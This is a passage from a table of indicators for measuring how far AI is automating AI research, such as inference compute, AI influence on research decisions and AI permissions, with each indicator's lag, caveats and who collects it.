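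| Compute for internal inference | AI labour used in research | Yes | Days to weeks | Changes with running costs | Companies |
| Capital share | Compute's share of research spending | Weakly | Months | Also rises with larger training runs | Companies |
| AI use in major decisions | AI's influence on research direction | Possibly | Weeks to months | Few decisions, subjective answers | Companies that survey it |
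| AI permissions | What AI may do without approval | Possibly | Days | Rules may differ from practice | Companies |
| Team experiments | Effect of more AI or compute on findings | Yes | Months | Expensive, with few findings to count | Nobody yet, as far as is public |
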